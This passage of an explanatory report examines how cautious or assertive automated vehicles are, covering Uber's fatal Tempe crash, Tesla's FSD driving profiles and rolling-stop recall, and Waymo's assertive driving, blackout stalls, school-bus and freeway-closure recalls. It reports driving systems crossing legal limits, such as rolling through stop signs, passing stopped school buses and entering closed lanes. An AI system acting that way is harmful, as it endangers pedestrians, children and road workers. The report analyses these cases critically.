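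Uber had also weakened that protection. In autumn 2017 it cut the operators in each car from two to one, after a tablet made it easier to log problems. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, this doubled the miles that a pair of operators could cover. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the footage, even though Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, reports that days before the crash a manager warned that some backup drivers lacked proper vetting and training.

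### Volvo's brakes were a separate matter

The XC90 came with a factory system that warned of collisions and braked automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was a separate decision from holding back the software's own braking, but early coverage confused the two. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber disabled Volvo's automatic braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". According to the NTSB's preliminary report, Uber gave that reason for not allowing emergency braking under computer control.

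Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two technical reasons for turning the factory system off. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which command would take priority. The cars returned to public roads nine months after the crash with both systems running.

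Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its factory system avoided her in 17, because braking delayed the car long enough for her to get clear, and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly above 43 mph, the speed at which the pedestrian function was designed to stop working. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, found more support for the result in a physical test. It drove a standard XC90 at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

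### How much difference the hold made

The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of what different braking rules would have achieved. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 21 or 22 metres from the point where it hit Herzberg. Police tests showed that it could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate, its stopping distance was

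19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 20.7 metres.

Instant full braking would therefore have stopped the car at about the point of impact. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the last row of the table includes a 0.2-second delay.

| Braking rule applied 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
| Uber's rules, as in the crash | 39 mph |
| No hold, other rules unchanged | Slightly below 39 mph |
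| No hold, brakes within Uber's limits even if a crash is unavoidable | 30–36 mph |
| The same, but braking force may build four times as fast | 22–26 mph |
| Full braking after a 0.2-second delay | 14–19 mph |

Removing the hold alone would have made little difference. The software would still have calculated that the collision was unavoidable within its limits and slowed the car only gently. The alarm would have sounded a second earlier, but Vasquez took about a second to start steering after she looked up, so she would have steered perhaps 0.2 seconds sooner. The software's design not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and its limit on how quickly braking force could build up, mattered more. Changing both would have given Herzberg a much better chance of surviving, and even a short delay in the car's arrival might have let her get out of its path.

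Better prediction would have helped more than any of these changes. Uber replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Stopping from that distance requires a deceleration of only about 2.6 m/s², well under half of Uber's limit, so the car could have braked normally without triggering the hold. The hold reduced false alarms but made misses more likely, while the new software reduced the risk of a miss without requiring more hard stops.

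### Pressure for a smoother ride

Uber was tracking passenger comfort well before the crash. Anand reported in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* that in March 2017 the company counted "bad experiences", such as hard braking or jerking that might startle a passenger. Its cars averaged one every two miles on one Arizona route and one every seven miles on another.

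A November 2018 investigation by Business Insider drew on seven current and former employees and on internal emails and documents. It found that a product document from a year earlier had set a target of no more than one bad experience per ride for a planned demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's emergency actions. Managers were also preparing a ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who employees said the managers feared might close the unit. Boing Boing (2018), citing the *New York Times*, also reports that the Arizona team hoped to give him a ride without human intervention, at a time when Uber's cars needed an intervention every 13 miles on average.

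The evidence for this pressure is good, but the evidence that it led to the hold is weaker. In their email, the engineers gave safety as the reason. They argued that sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if other drivers were inattentive, and that in a real emergency the operator should already have taken over. The link to comfort rests on the timing and on one employee's remark that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. The email may not describe the setting used in the Tempe car. Business Insider describes a car that could not brake hard at all, while the NTSB describes one that could brake hard after a hold if this would prevent a collision. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* reports that Khosrowshahi told staff the article did not truly reflect the unit, but conceded that "we have screwed up".

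The NTSB's data show that the software tracked Herzberg throughout but wrongly predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. This fits poorly with another early explanation. Fox Business' *Uber self-driving car accident caused by software flaw* relayed a report that Uber had tuned the software too far towards ignoring harmless objects such as plastic bags.

### Who or what was to blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

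Visual Expert, a site on human factors, objects that this list leaves out the driving software, including its deliberate one-second delay. The list does omit the software, but the NTSB addressed its design in the findings. It accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action might be technically reasonable in a system under development, but concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads riskier. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* argues that because every prototype makes dangerous mistakes, the main fault lay in how the operator was chosen and supervised, and it holds Uber responsible for that choice.

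After the prediction failure, and with Vasquez looking at her phone, Uber's braking rules meant that the car did almost nothing in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had chosen to rely on her attention during those seconds, but the car didn't alert her when they began. The hold on braking caused neither the prediction failure nor her distraction.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. It shortened the hold on braking in stages, checking the effect, and then removed it. The revised software braked hard even if that would only reduce the severity of a crash, and braking force could build up four times as fast. It kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber also put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera that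 sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the operator in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

Uber told the NTSB that these changes had not increased hard braking for false alarms. That would be expected if better prediction had improved the trade-off curve, but the comparison is weak. Uber gave the NTSB no false-alarm rates, and its cars were now driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe. A slower car has more time to respond and needs emergency braking less often, so the Pittsburgh result doesn't show that Uber could have removed the hold in Tempe without causing more hard braking for false alarms.

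## Tesla's driver-selected profiles: rolling stops and "Mad Max"

Uber's engineers decided how readily the Tempe car would brake, but Tesla leaves part of that kind of decision to the driver. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates on most kinds of road, and the driver picks one of several named profiles that make it more or less assertive. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reports that Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany objected that the old name was misleading.

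### What the profiles change

Tesla introduced the first three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, in 2021. Cristovao, writing for the website Not a Tesla App, reported that they changed following distance, acceleration and lane changes, among other things. A car in Chill left a longer gap to the vehicle ahead and changed lanes less often to gain speed. InsideEVs reports that the profiles also affected how the car handled yellow lights and whether it made rolling stops, in which a car slows at a stop sign but doesn't halt. It also reports that the difference between the profiles was not very noticeable in ordinary driving.

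An older version of Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists the profiles Chill, Standard and Hurry, with Standard as the default. Drivers could also set a maximum speed as a percentage above the limit, so choosing 10% on a 30 mph street capped the car at 33 mph. In October 2025, Tesla added a slower profile, Sloth, and a faster one, Mad Max, a name it had previously used for a lane-change setting. The current US manual, under the same title, describes five profiles.

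| Profile | Speed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | More conservative choice of lane than Chill |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes | As few as possible |
| Standard | Normal, matching the flow of traffic | Not specified |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent than Hurry |

The manual gives no speeds in miles per hour for any of the profiles. The steering-wheel control that used to set an exact margin over the limit now switches between profiles, and the car sets its speed based on the profile, the limit and the surrounding traffic. Drivers have a wider range of styles to choose from but can no longer set an exact margin. Tesla decides how assertively the car drives under each profile and can change that in the next software update.

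Tesla also sets the default profile. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (January 2026) described a slower default for new owners, and the US manual now lists the default as Sloth. After a driver picks another profile, however, the car keeps it for the next trip. Someone who selects Mad Max for a motorway journey will start the next morning's school run in Mad Max unless they change it.

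### Rolling through stop signs

Tesla released the rolling-stop feature to test drivers in October 2020, a year before it introduced profiles. The Drive reports that drivers who selected the 2021 Average or Assertive profile saw a notice that the car "may perform rolling stops", while those who selected Chill did not.

Tesla described the rolling-stop feature in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The car could roll only through all-way stops, where traffic from every direction must halt, and only if the driver's profile settings allowed it. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to be travelling below 5.6 mph, with sufficient visibility, and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If all these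 conditions held, it drove through at 0.1 to 5.6 mph; otherwise it stopped completely.

NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars, and it removed the feature from all profiles with a software update. NHTSA objected that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. Most states also require a full stop. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", as Claims Journal (2022) reports. He said the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians. Tesla told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to the feature.

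A full stop at an empty junction delays the driver without protecting anyone, so the rolling stop did remove some overcaution. It becomes dangerous when the car wrongly judges a junction to be empty. The Drive points out that the conditions for rolling depend on the car correctly recognising the type of junction, the speed limits and everyone nearby. If the cameras miss a cyclist and the other conditions are met, the car will roll through. A full stop offers some protection against that error because it gives the cameras more time to detect the cyclist and the cyclist time to get across.

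Tesla's statement that it knew of no crashes is weak evidence of safety, because Tesla did not say how many rolling stops its cars had made. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in n. The crash rate could therefore be as high as about one in 33,000 after 100,000 rolling stops without a crash, or one in 3.3 million after ten million. Even a reliable crash rate would have to be compared with the rate for full stops at similar junctions to show whether rolling stops were more dangerous. NHTSA had no such comparison either, and the filing contains no estimate of how much the feature increased the risk.

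Koopman and Widen's objection to automating a breach of the law applies directly here. Tesla's filing lists 100% of the recalled cars as having the defect, because the feature worked as Tesla designed it. The recall removed an option for drivers without repairing any malfunction.

### The 2023 recall

A year later, NHTSA asked Tesla to recall every car with FSD Beta, as the system was then called, regardless of which profile the driver used. Tesla agreed to recall 362,758 cars "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", according to its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023).

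Most of NHTSA's concerns were about junctions. The car might drive through a stale yellow light, one that is about to turn red, or go straight on from a turn-only lane. The filing also mentions the "perceived duration" of the car's stop at some stop signs, particularly when nobody else was around. Fortune (2023) describes this as not coming to a complete stop. Tesla had removed the deliberate rolling stop, but NHTSA still wasn't satisfied with how the cars behaved at stop signs.

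The remaining concern was that the car might not adjust its speed properly in some zones where the limit changes, because of the signs it had detected, the margin over the limit that the driver had set, or both. The filing includes that margin in its description of the defect even though drivers chose it themselves, so their choice did not exempt Tesla from a recall.

Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. It promised an update to "improve" how the car handled all four situations. The filing gives no violation rates, and no count of needless stops that would show whether the update made the cars more hesitant.

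### Mad Max

In its release notes for Mad Max, Tesla promises "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry and states that the driver is responsible for the car's speed at all times. Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025), which reproduces the notes, also lists a change to every profile: "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed."

Reports of speeding soon followed. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* relays observations of cars driving at least 15 mph over the limit and failing to stop at stop signs. Jalopnik concludes that because the cameras can read the signs, the system must be choosing to break the law. That is plausible for speeding, since the profile exists to make the car faster, but less convincing for stop signs. Tesla does not mention rolling stops in its release notes, and it warns in the manual that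 in rare cases FSD may fail to stop for a sign. The missed stops could therefore be ordinary errors that would also occur in Chill.

On 24 October 2025, NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information about the profile. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the agency added that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" and for obeying traffic laws. This was a request for information, not a formal defect investigation, despite Jalopnik's headline.

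NHTSA had opened a formal investigation of FSD on 7 October for other reasons. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million cars and cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports involve cars running red lights or entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. NHTSA collected these reports before Tesla released Mad Max, and the document doesn't mention profiles, so the crashes and injuries are not evidence about Mad Max.

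### The profiles and inquiries in late 2026

Mad Max remains available in the United States and appears in the August 2026 release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7*. In October, Tesla extended the speed profiles to cars with older computers. Tessie's *2026.38.5.10 release notes & statistics* lists Sloth for those cars but doesn't mention Mad Max. In the same notes, Tesla promises "fewer false slowdowns" but gives no figures for these or for failures to slow down when necessary.

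Drivers elsewhere have different options. The Driven tested the software in Australia in June 2026 and found every profile up to Hurry, but no Mad Max. Tesla's manual for the Dutch market, also titled *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists no profiles. To have the car exceed the detected speed limit, drivers there must set a fixed percentage above it. They can instead let the car adjust its maximum speed to what it detects on the road.

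NHTSA has published no outcome of its Mad Max inquiry, and its wider investigation has moved slowly. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand for possible traffic violations in January 2026. After that, it expected to process only ten confirmed incidents per week. Electrek reported that the investigation was still open in March, and by early December there was no public sign that NHTSA had closed it, upgraded it or obtained a recall.

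No public data compare violations or crashes by profile. The investigation may not produce any, because NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) lists 33 details for Tesla to provide about each incident, including whether the driver was on a free trial, but not which profile was selected. The vehicle logs that NHTSA also requested might show the profile. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA that Tesla's published safety figures appeared misleading and incomplete, and that the agency's own data collection had dangerous gaps.

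Even a table of crashes per mile for each profile could mislead. Drivers may choose Mad Max mainly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, or the people who choose it may be less careful in general. A fairer test would compare the same drivers on the same roads in different profiles. It would also need a measure of overcaution. Tesla could get a rough one by tracking how often drivers press the accelerator because they find the car too timid, and how often they brake because they find it too bold. If switching from Standard to Hurry made drivers press the accelerator less and the brake more, the car would be too timid less often but too bold more often, at least in drivers' view.

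### Should the driver choose?

Owners who like Mad Max say it suits the traffic they drive in. TeslaMagz, an enthusiast site, quotes one who called it "perfect for LA traffic" and others who found that it kept up with surrounding cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said it worked best in dense daytime traffic. Where most people drive above the limit, a car that keeps to it gets tailgated and overtaken. Drivers also know things that Tesla can't, such as whether they are late or a child in the back feels sick. They have always chosen their own speed, and they remain liable for the result. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which approved the system for use in the Netherlands, also says the driver stays responsible and must remain in control.

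The driver gets the time saved but shares the risk with other people. In the truck example from the first section, a needless wait has a penalty of 1 and a collision has a penalty of 99. If a third of the collision's harm falls on the driver, and the driver counts only that third, the threshold for passing rises from 1% to 1/(1 + 33), or about 2.9%. That setting roughly doubled collisions in the example. This driver is not reckless and may have weighed their own interests correctly.

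Making drivers liable for the harm they do to others only partly corrects this, because insurance spreads the cost, most speeding goes unpunished, and compensation can't undo a death. Liability also has little effect on a driver who has no time to intervene. Drivers can supervise speed fairly easily, since they can see it on the display and turn it down. It is much harder to correct a car that suddenly rolls past a stop sign or swings into an oncoming lane, and NHTSA is examining in its wider investigation whether such moves leave drivers enough time. Tesla tells drivers in the manual never to predict where FSD will stop or continue through a junction. It is hard to hold drivers responsible for choosing a driving style when they can't know what the car will do in it.

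Pedestrians and other drivers don't choose the profile and can't tell from outside the car that its driver picked Mad Max. If a car does 45 mph on a 30 mph street, its braking distance is 2.25 times what it would be at the limit. Pedestrians don't choose the temperaments of human drivers either, but an impatient human affects one car at a time, while Tesla can offer assertive driving to a whole fleet with one update, or withdraw it as it did with rolling stops.

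Traffic law gives pedestrians an indirect say in how cars drive, which is why D'Amato and colleagues want automated cars to follow it. Letting drivers choose a profile is therefore much easier to defend when every option is legal. Few people would object if a driver chose a longer following distance, fewer lane changes or a speed below the limit. A profile that exceeds the limit lets the driver overrule a compromise meant to protect everyone on the road. Requiring one common setting for all cars would go further than requiring them to follow the law, and would also remove the harmless choices.

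US regulators have been inconsistent on this point. NHTSA got the rolling stop removed and treated a driver's chosen speed margin as part of a defect, but it responded publicly to Mad Max by saying that the human is responsible. InsideEVs reports that when Tesla sought wider approval in Europe, Hans Nordin of the Swedish Transport Agency argued that the system should not be allowed to exceed the speed limit. Finland's regulator, Traficom, noted that current rules do not even allow the car to match the speed of other traffic when the system cannot reliably determine the limit. The same issue arises with Tesla's driverless taxis, which have no driver to hold liable. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that they speed past schools (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

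## Waymo's change from polite to assertive driving

Waymo's taxis have no driver to choose a profile, so the company decides how assertively the whole fleet drives. For years its cars in San Francisco were extremely polite. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars that gave way to anyone who reached a stop sign at the same moment. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, and until recently she wouldn't take a Waymo downtown. She now finds the cars manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass other vehicles closely enough to startle her.

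Waymo made this change on purpose. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management there, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" and could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco otherwise. He said cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. The disruption grows with the size of the fleet, and a thousand hesitant cars can slow a city.

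Ludwick's example was the stopped delivery truck from the first section. A driver must not cross a double yellow line, but must not obstruct traffic either. A human would cross the line to get around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

Bindley also reports behaviour that can't be explained by a conflict between rules. In September 2025, police in San Bruno saw a Waymo make a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign and pulled it over, although California law did not yet let them cite a car without a driver. At a four-way stop, another Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. Another resident had heard from a friend about a rolling stop. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully, and Ludwick would not comment on particular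 incidents.

### The blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In uncertain cases, a car could also request advice from remote assistance, a service in which a human elsewhere tells the car what seems safest but doesn't steer it. The car then normally proceeds. During the blackout, so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of them stood in the road waiting for a response.

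Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Videos showed Waymos stopped at blocked junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he phoned the company's chief executive to get the cars off the road after hearing that they were blocking some emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

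A calculation with invented staffing figures shows how a cautious habit can fail suddenly. Suppose 20 remote agents each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, 1,000 cars that each send one question an hour produce about 17 a minute, and the agents keep up. In a blackout, each moving car might send a question every 20 minutes, which starts at 50 a minute. Cars waiting for an answer send no new questions, so the backlog grows until 200 cars are stopped, each for about five minutes, and the 800 still moving send only 40 questions a minute. Tripling the rate at which each moving car sends questions therefore leaves a fifth of the fleet blocking the road.

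Experts who spoke to Axios suspected another cause, that the blackout had disrupted mobile phone networks and cut the cars off from their remote advisers. Waymo's later account describes the backlog but doesn't mention a loss of phone service. If the experts were right, hiring more advisers wouldn't have helped, and the cars need a safe way to proceed or pull over when they get no answer. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, argued that the blackout was not an unusual case, because California often loses power. Philip Koopman, Widen's co-author, worried about what the fleet would do in an earthquake.

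Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it first deployed the cars, and would adjust them to suit a larger fleet. It would also send the cars information about power cuts so that they could act "more decisively". This information makes a car's assessment of a signal more accurate because it changes the base rate. On an ordinary day, a signal that looks dark might be a lit one that the cameras can't detect properly, but during a known blackout it is very probably dark. The car can therefore request fewer checks without taking more risk. Letting it proceed at a lower level of certainty would also reduce the number of checks, but the car would miss more cases where one was needed.

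Waymo hasn't published enough to show how much of each it did. It reported how many dark traffic signals its cars passed through, but not how many queries they sent, how long they waited or how often they misjudged a junction.

In July 2026, NHTSA warned robotaxi companies to keep their vehicles from obstructing first responders and gave them until the end of the month to make the necessary changes, according to KSTE's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). Waymo was then providing more than 500,000 rides a week. Regulators had joined passengers in pressing the company to keep its cars out of the way. Waymo's cars already had a feature for this, and it had caused trouble around school buses the previous autumn.

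### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, and stay stopped, because children may be about to cross. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

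Waymo explained the cause in a filing with the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The feature had caused no known trouble of this kind until Waymo changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. Waymo made that change in a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car stopping for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

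The first known case occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. It sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November, and on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses, its safety board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions. The citations were dated between 25 September and 14 November. The corrected software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing.

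The Austin district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The update didn't reach every car until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars without it. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that the cars would obey the law. That would have protected children even if the cars kept misjudging buses, but it would have meant fewer rides during those hours. Waymo refused, saying it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

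### A wrong answer from remote assistance

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, says an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for a reply, a fourth car passed. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. A car following it did the same, and nobody was hurt.

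The Waymo behaved more cautiously than any of the five human drivers until it received the answer. It also didn't repeat the fault that Waymo had corrected in November, since it didn't move until a human agent gave it a reason to go. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer.

The case exposes a weakness in treating an adviser's answer as final. Horvitz's calculation in the first section, which favoured asking over a wide range, assumed that the answer was always right. Suppose instead that the car estimates an 80% chance that the bus's signals are active, and that an agent gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

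(0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.98) ≈ 7.5%.

That is still one chance in thirteen, which is far too high when waiting takes perhaps half a minute and a child may be in the road. If a second agent independently gave the same answer, the chance would fall to about 0.2%. In practice it would fall less, because two agents looking at the same poor view would often make the same mistake. Asking a second agent would also double the number of answers needed from remote staff, which Waymo would especially want to avoid in a blackout.

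A better rule could let an adviser keep the car stopped but not release it past anything the car still rates as a probable school bus. The car would then sometimes wait needlessly behind a parked bus.

### The recall query

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall's remedy worked. According to Claims Journal, the query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA has reviewed took place after November 2025, when Waymo said that every affected car had the fix. The article contains no reply from Waymo. When it announced the recall, Waymo said the update had solved the problem and promised to keep analysing the cars' performance and making fixes.

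The fix may have reduced violations even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and roughly eight or nine months of school passed between the correction and the query. If the number of cars and bus encounters per month had stayed the same, a correction that cut the rate of violations by three quarters would have left about as many incidents after it as before. With a larger fleet, an even greater reduction could have left that many. But a car that still passes school buses has not been adequately repaired, however much the rate fell, and the incident on East Oltorf Street shows that at least one violation had a cause the correction didn't address.

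### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's other serious trouble in 2026 was on freeways. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Elliot Slade, who was riding in one of them with his fiancée, said that it reached 70 mph in the construction lane and that nobody answered when they called for help (The Washington Times, 2026).

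Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), attributes the behaviour to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo stopped driving on freeways, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began to return to freeways on 25 June. By then it had improved the software's recognition of construction zones and given these zones more priority relative to other hazards. It had also made the cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in a construction zone, which reduces the harm from a wrong decision.

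In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman doubts the company's habit of correcting software quickly and recalling it later. He writes that the failures call into question how Waymo tests such corrections. He also asks whether corrections have become harder to get right because of a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which engineers train one large model to drive instead of writing separate rules that they can edit one at a time. The recall filings don't settle that question.

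The incursions resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. The last three incursions may have happened before that update, because California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dates an incursion by three cars, on US Route 101 near Burlingame, to 5 November, and this may be the same incident. If the three did happen on 9 November, they would be strong evidence that the update was inadequate.

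On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past the California Highway Patrol during a traffic break and went briefly onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars in a traffic break weave slowly across all the lanes with flashing lights to hold traffic back while crews clear the road ahead. Human drivers work out from what the police are doing that they should stay behind, since no sign or painted line indicates it.

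On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. It found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The DMV told KQED that these incursions happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo pointed out that the incursions on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It then took its driverless cars off freeways in its other markets too. It still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

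On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars for this fault on 6 November.

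### Did assertiveness cause the violations?

Waymo's shift to more assertive driving may not explain all of these violations. To blame a violation on assertiveness, one needs some reason to think the car recognized the situation and went ahead anyway. A car that failed to detect a closure sign would have driven past it under a more cautious setting too.

| Violation | Did the car recognise the situation? | Likeliest cause |
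|---|---|---|
| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a truck | Yes | Assertiveness, by design |
| U-turn in San Bruno | Unknown | Missed sign, map error or assertiveness |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes, at first | Wrong prediction combined with a rule to clear the way |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | It suspected a school bus | Wrong human advice |
| Closed freeway lanes, April and May 2026 | Not always | Failed recognition, wrong priorities or both |
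| Police traffic break | Probably not | Misunderstood police, perhaps with a readiness to overtake |
| Collision where an officer directed traffic | Yes, at first | Lost sight of the officer |

Some of the smaller incidents in San Francisco fit assertiveness well. Setting off early at a four-way stop and accelerating the moment a pedestrian is clear both save time. Changing lanes without signalling does not, so it looks more like an error. Each incident was also a single observation by someone who was already talking about how the cars had changed, and people who expect pushy driving will notice more of it.

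The school-bus fault is the best evidence that trying to cure overcaution caused violations, although Waymo never specifically made its cars more willing to pass school buses. It gave them a rule against blocking traffic, then changed their predictions in a way that triggered the rule at the wrong time. Each car wrongly predicted that it was blocking traffic and responded by driving past children. Without the rule, the same wrong prediction would have left the car stopped harmlessly behind the bus, but the rule had apparently been safe until Waymo changed the predictions.

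The new predictions in the August release could have made Waymo's cars more assertive in general, because a car that can predict more confidently what others will do can pull out sooner and pass closer. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, the same month that one of Bindley's witnesses saw two Waymos zigzag through a tunnel and police stopped the car in San Bruno. The timing is weak evidence, however, and Waymo has not said that the new predictions had this effect.

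The construction-zone cases, as Waymo explains them, don't fit well on a scale from timid to bold. A car that drives between cones to avoid some other hazard is being cautious, but it puts itself in worse danger. Making it more cautious overall might not help, because it would then try even harder to avoid the first hazard. It needs a better estimate of which danger is greater.

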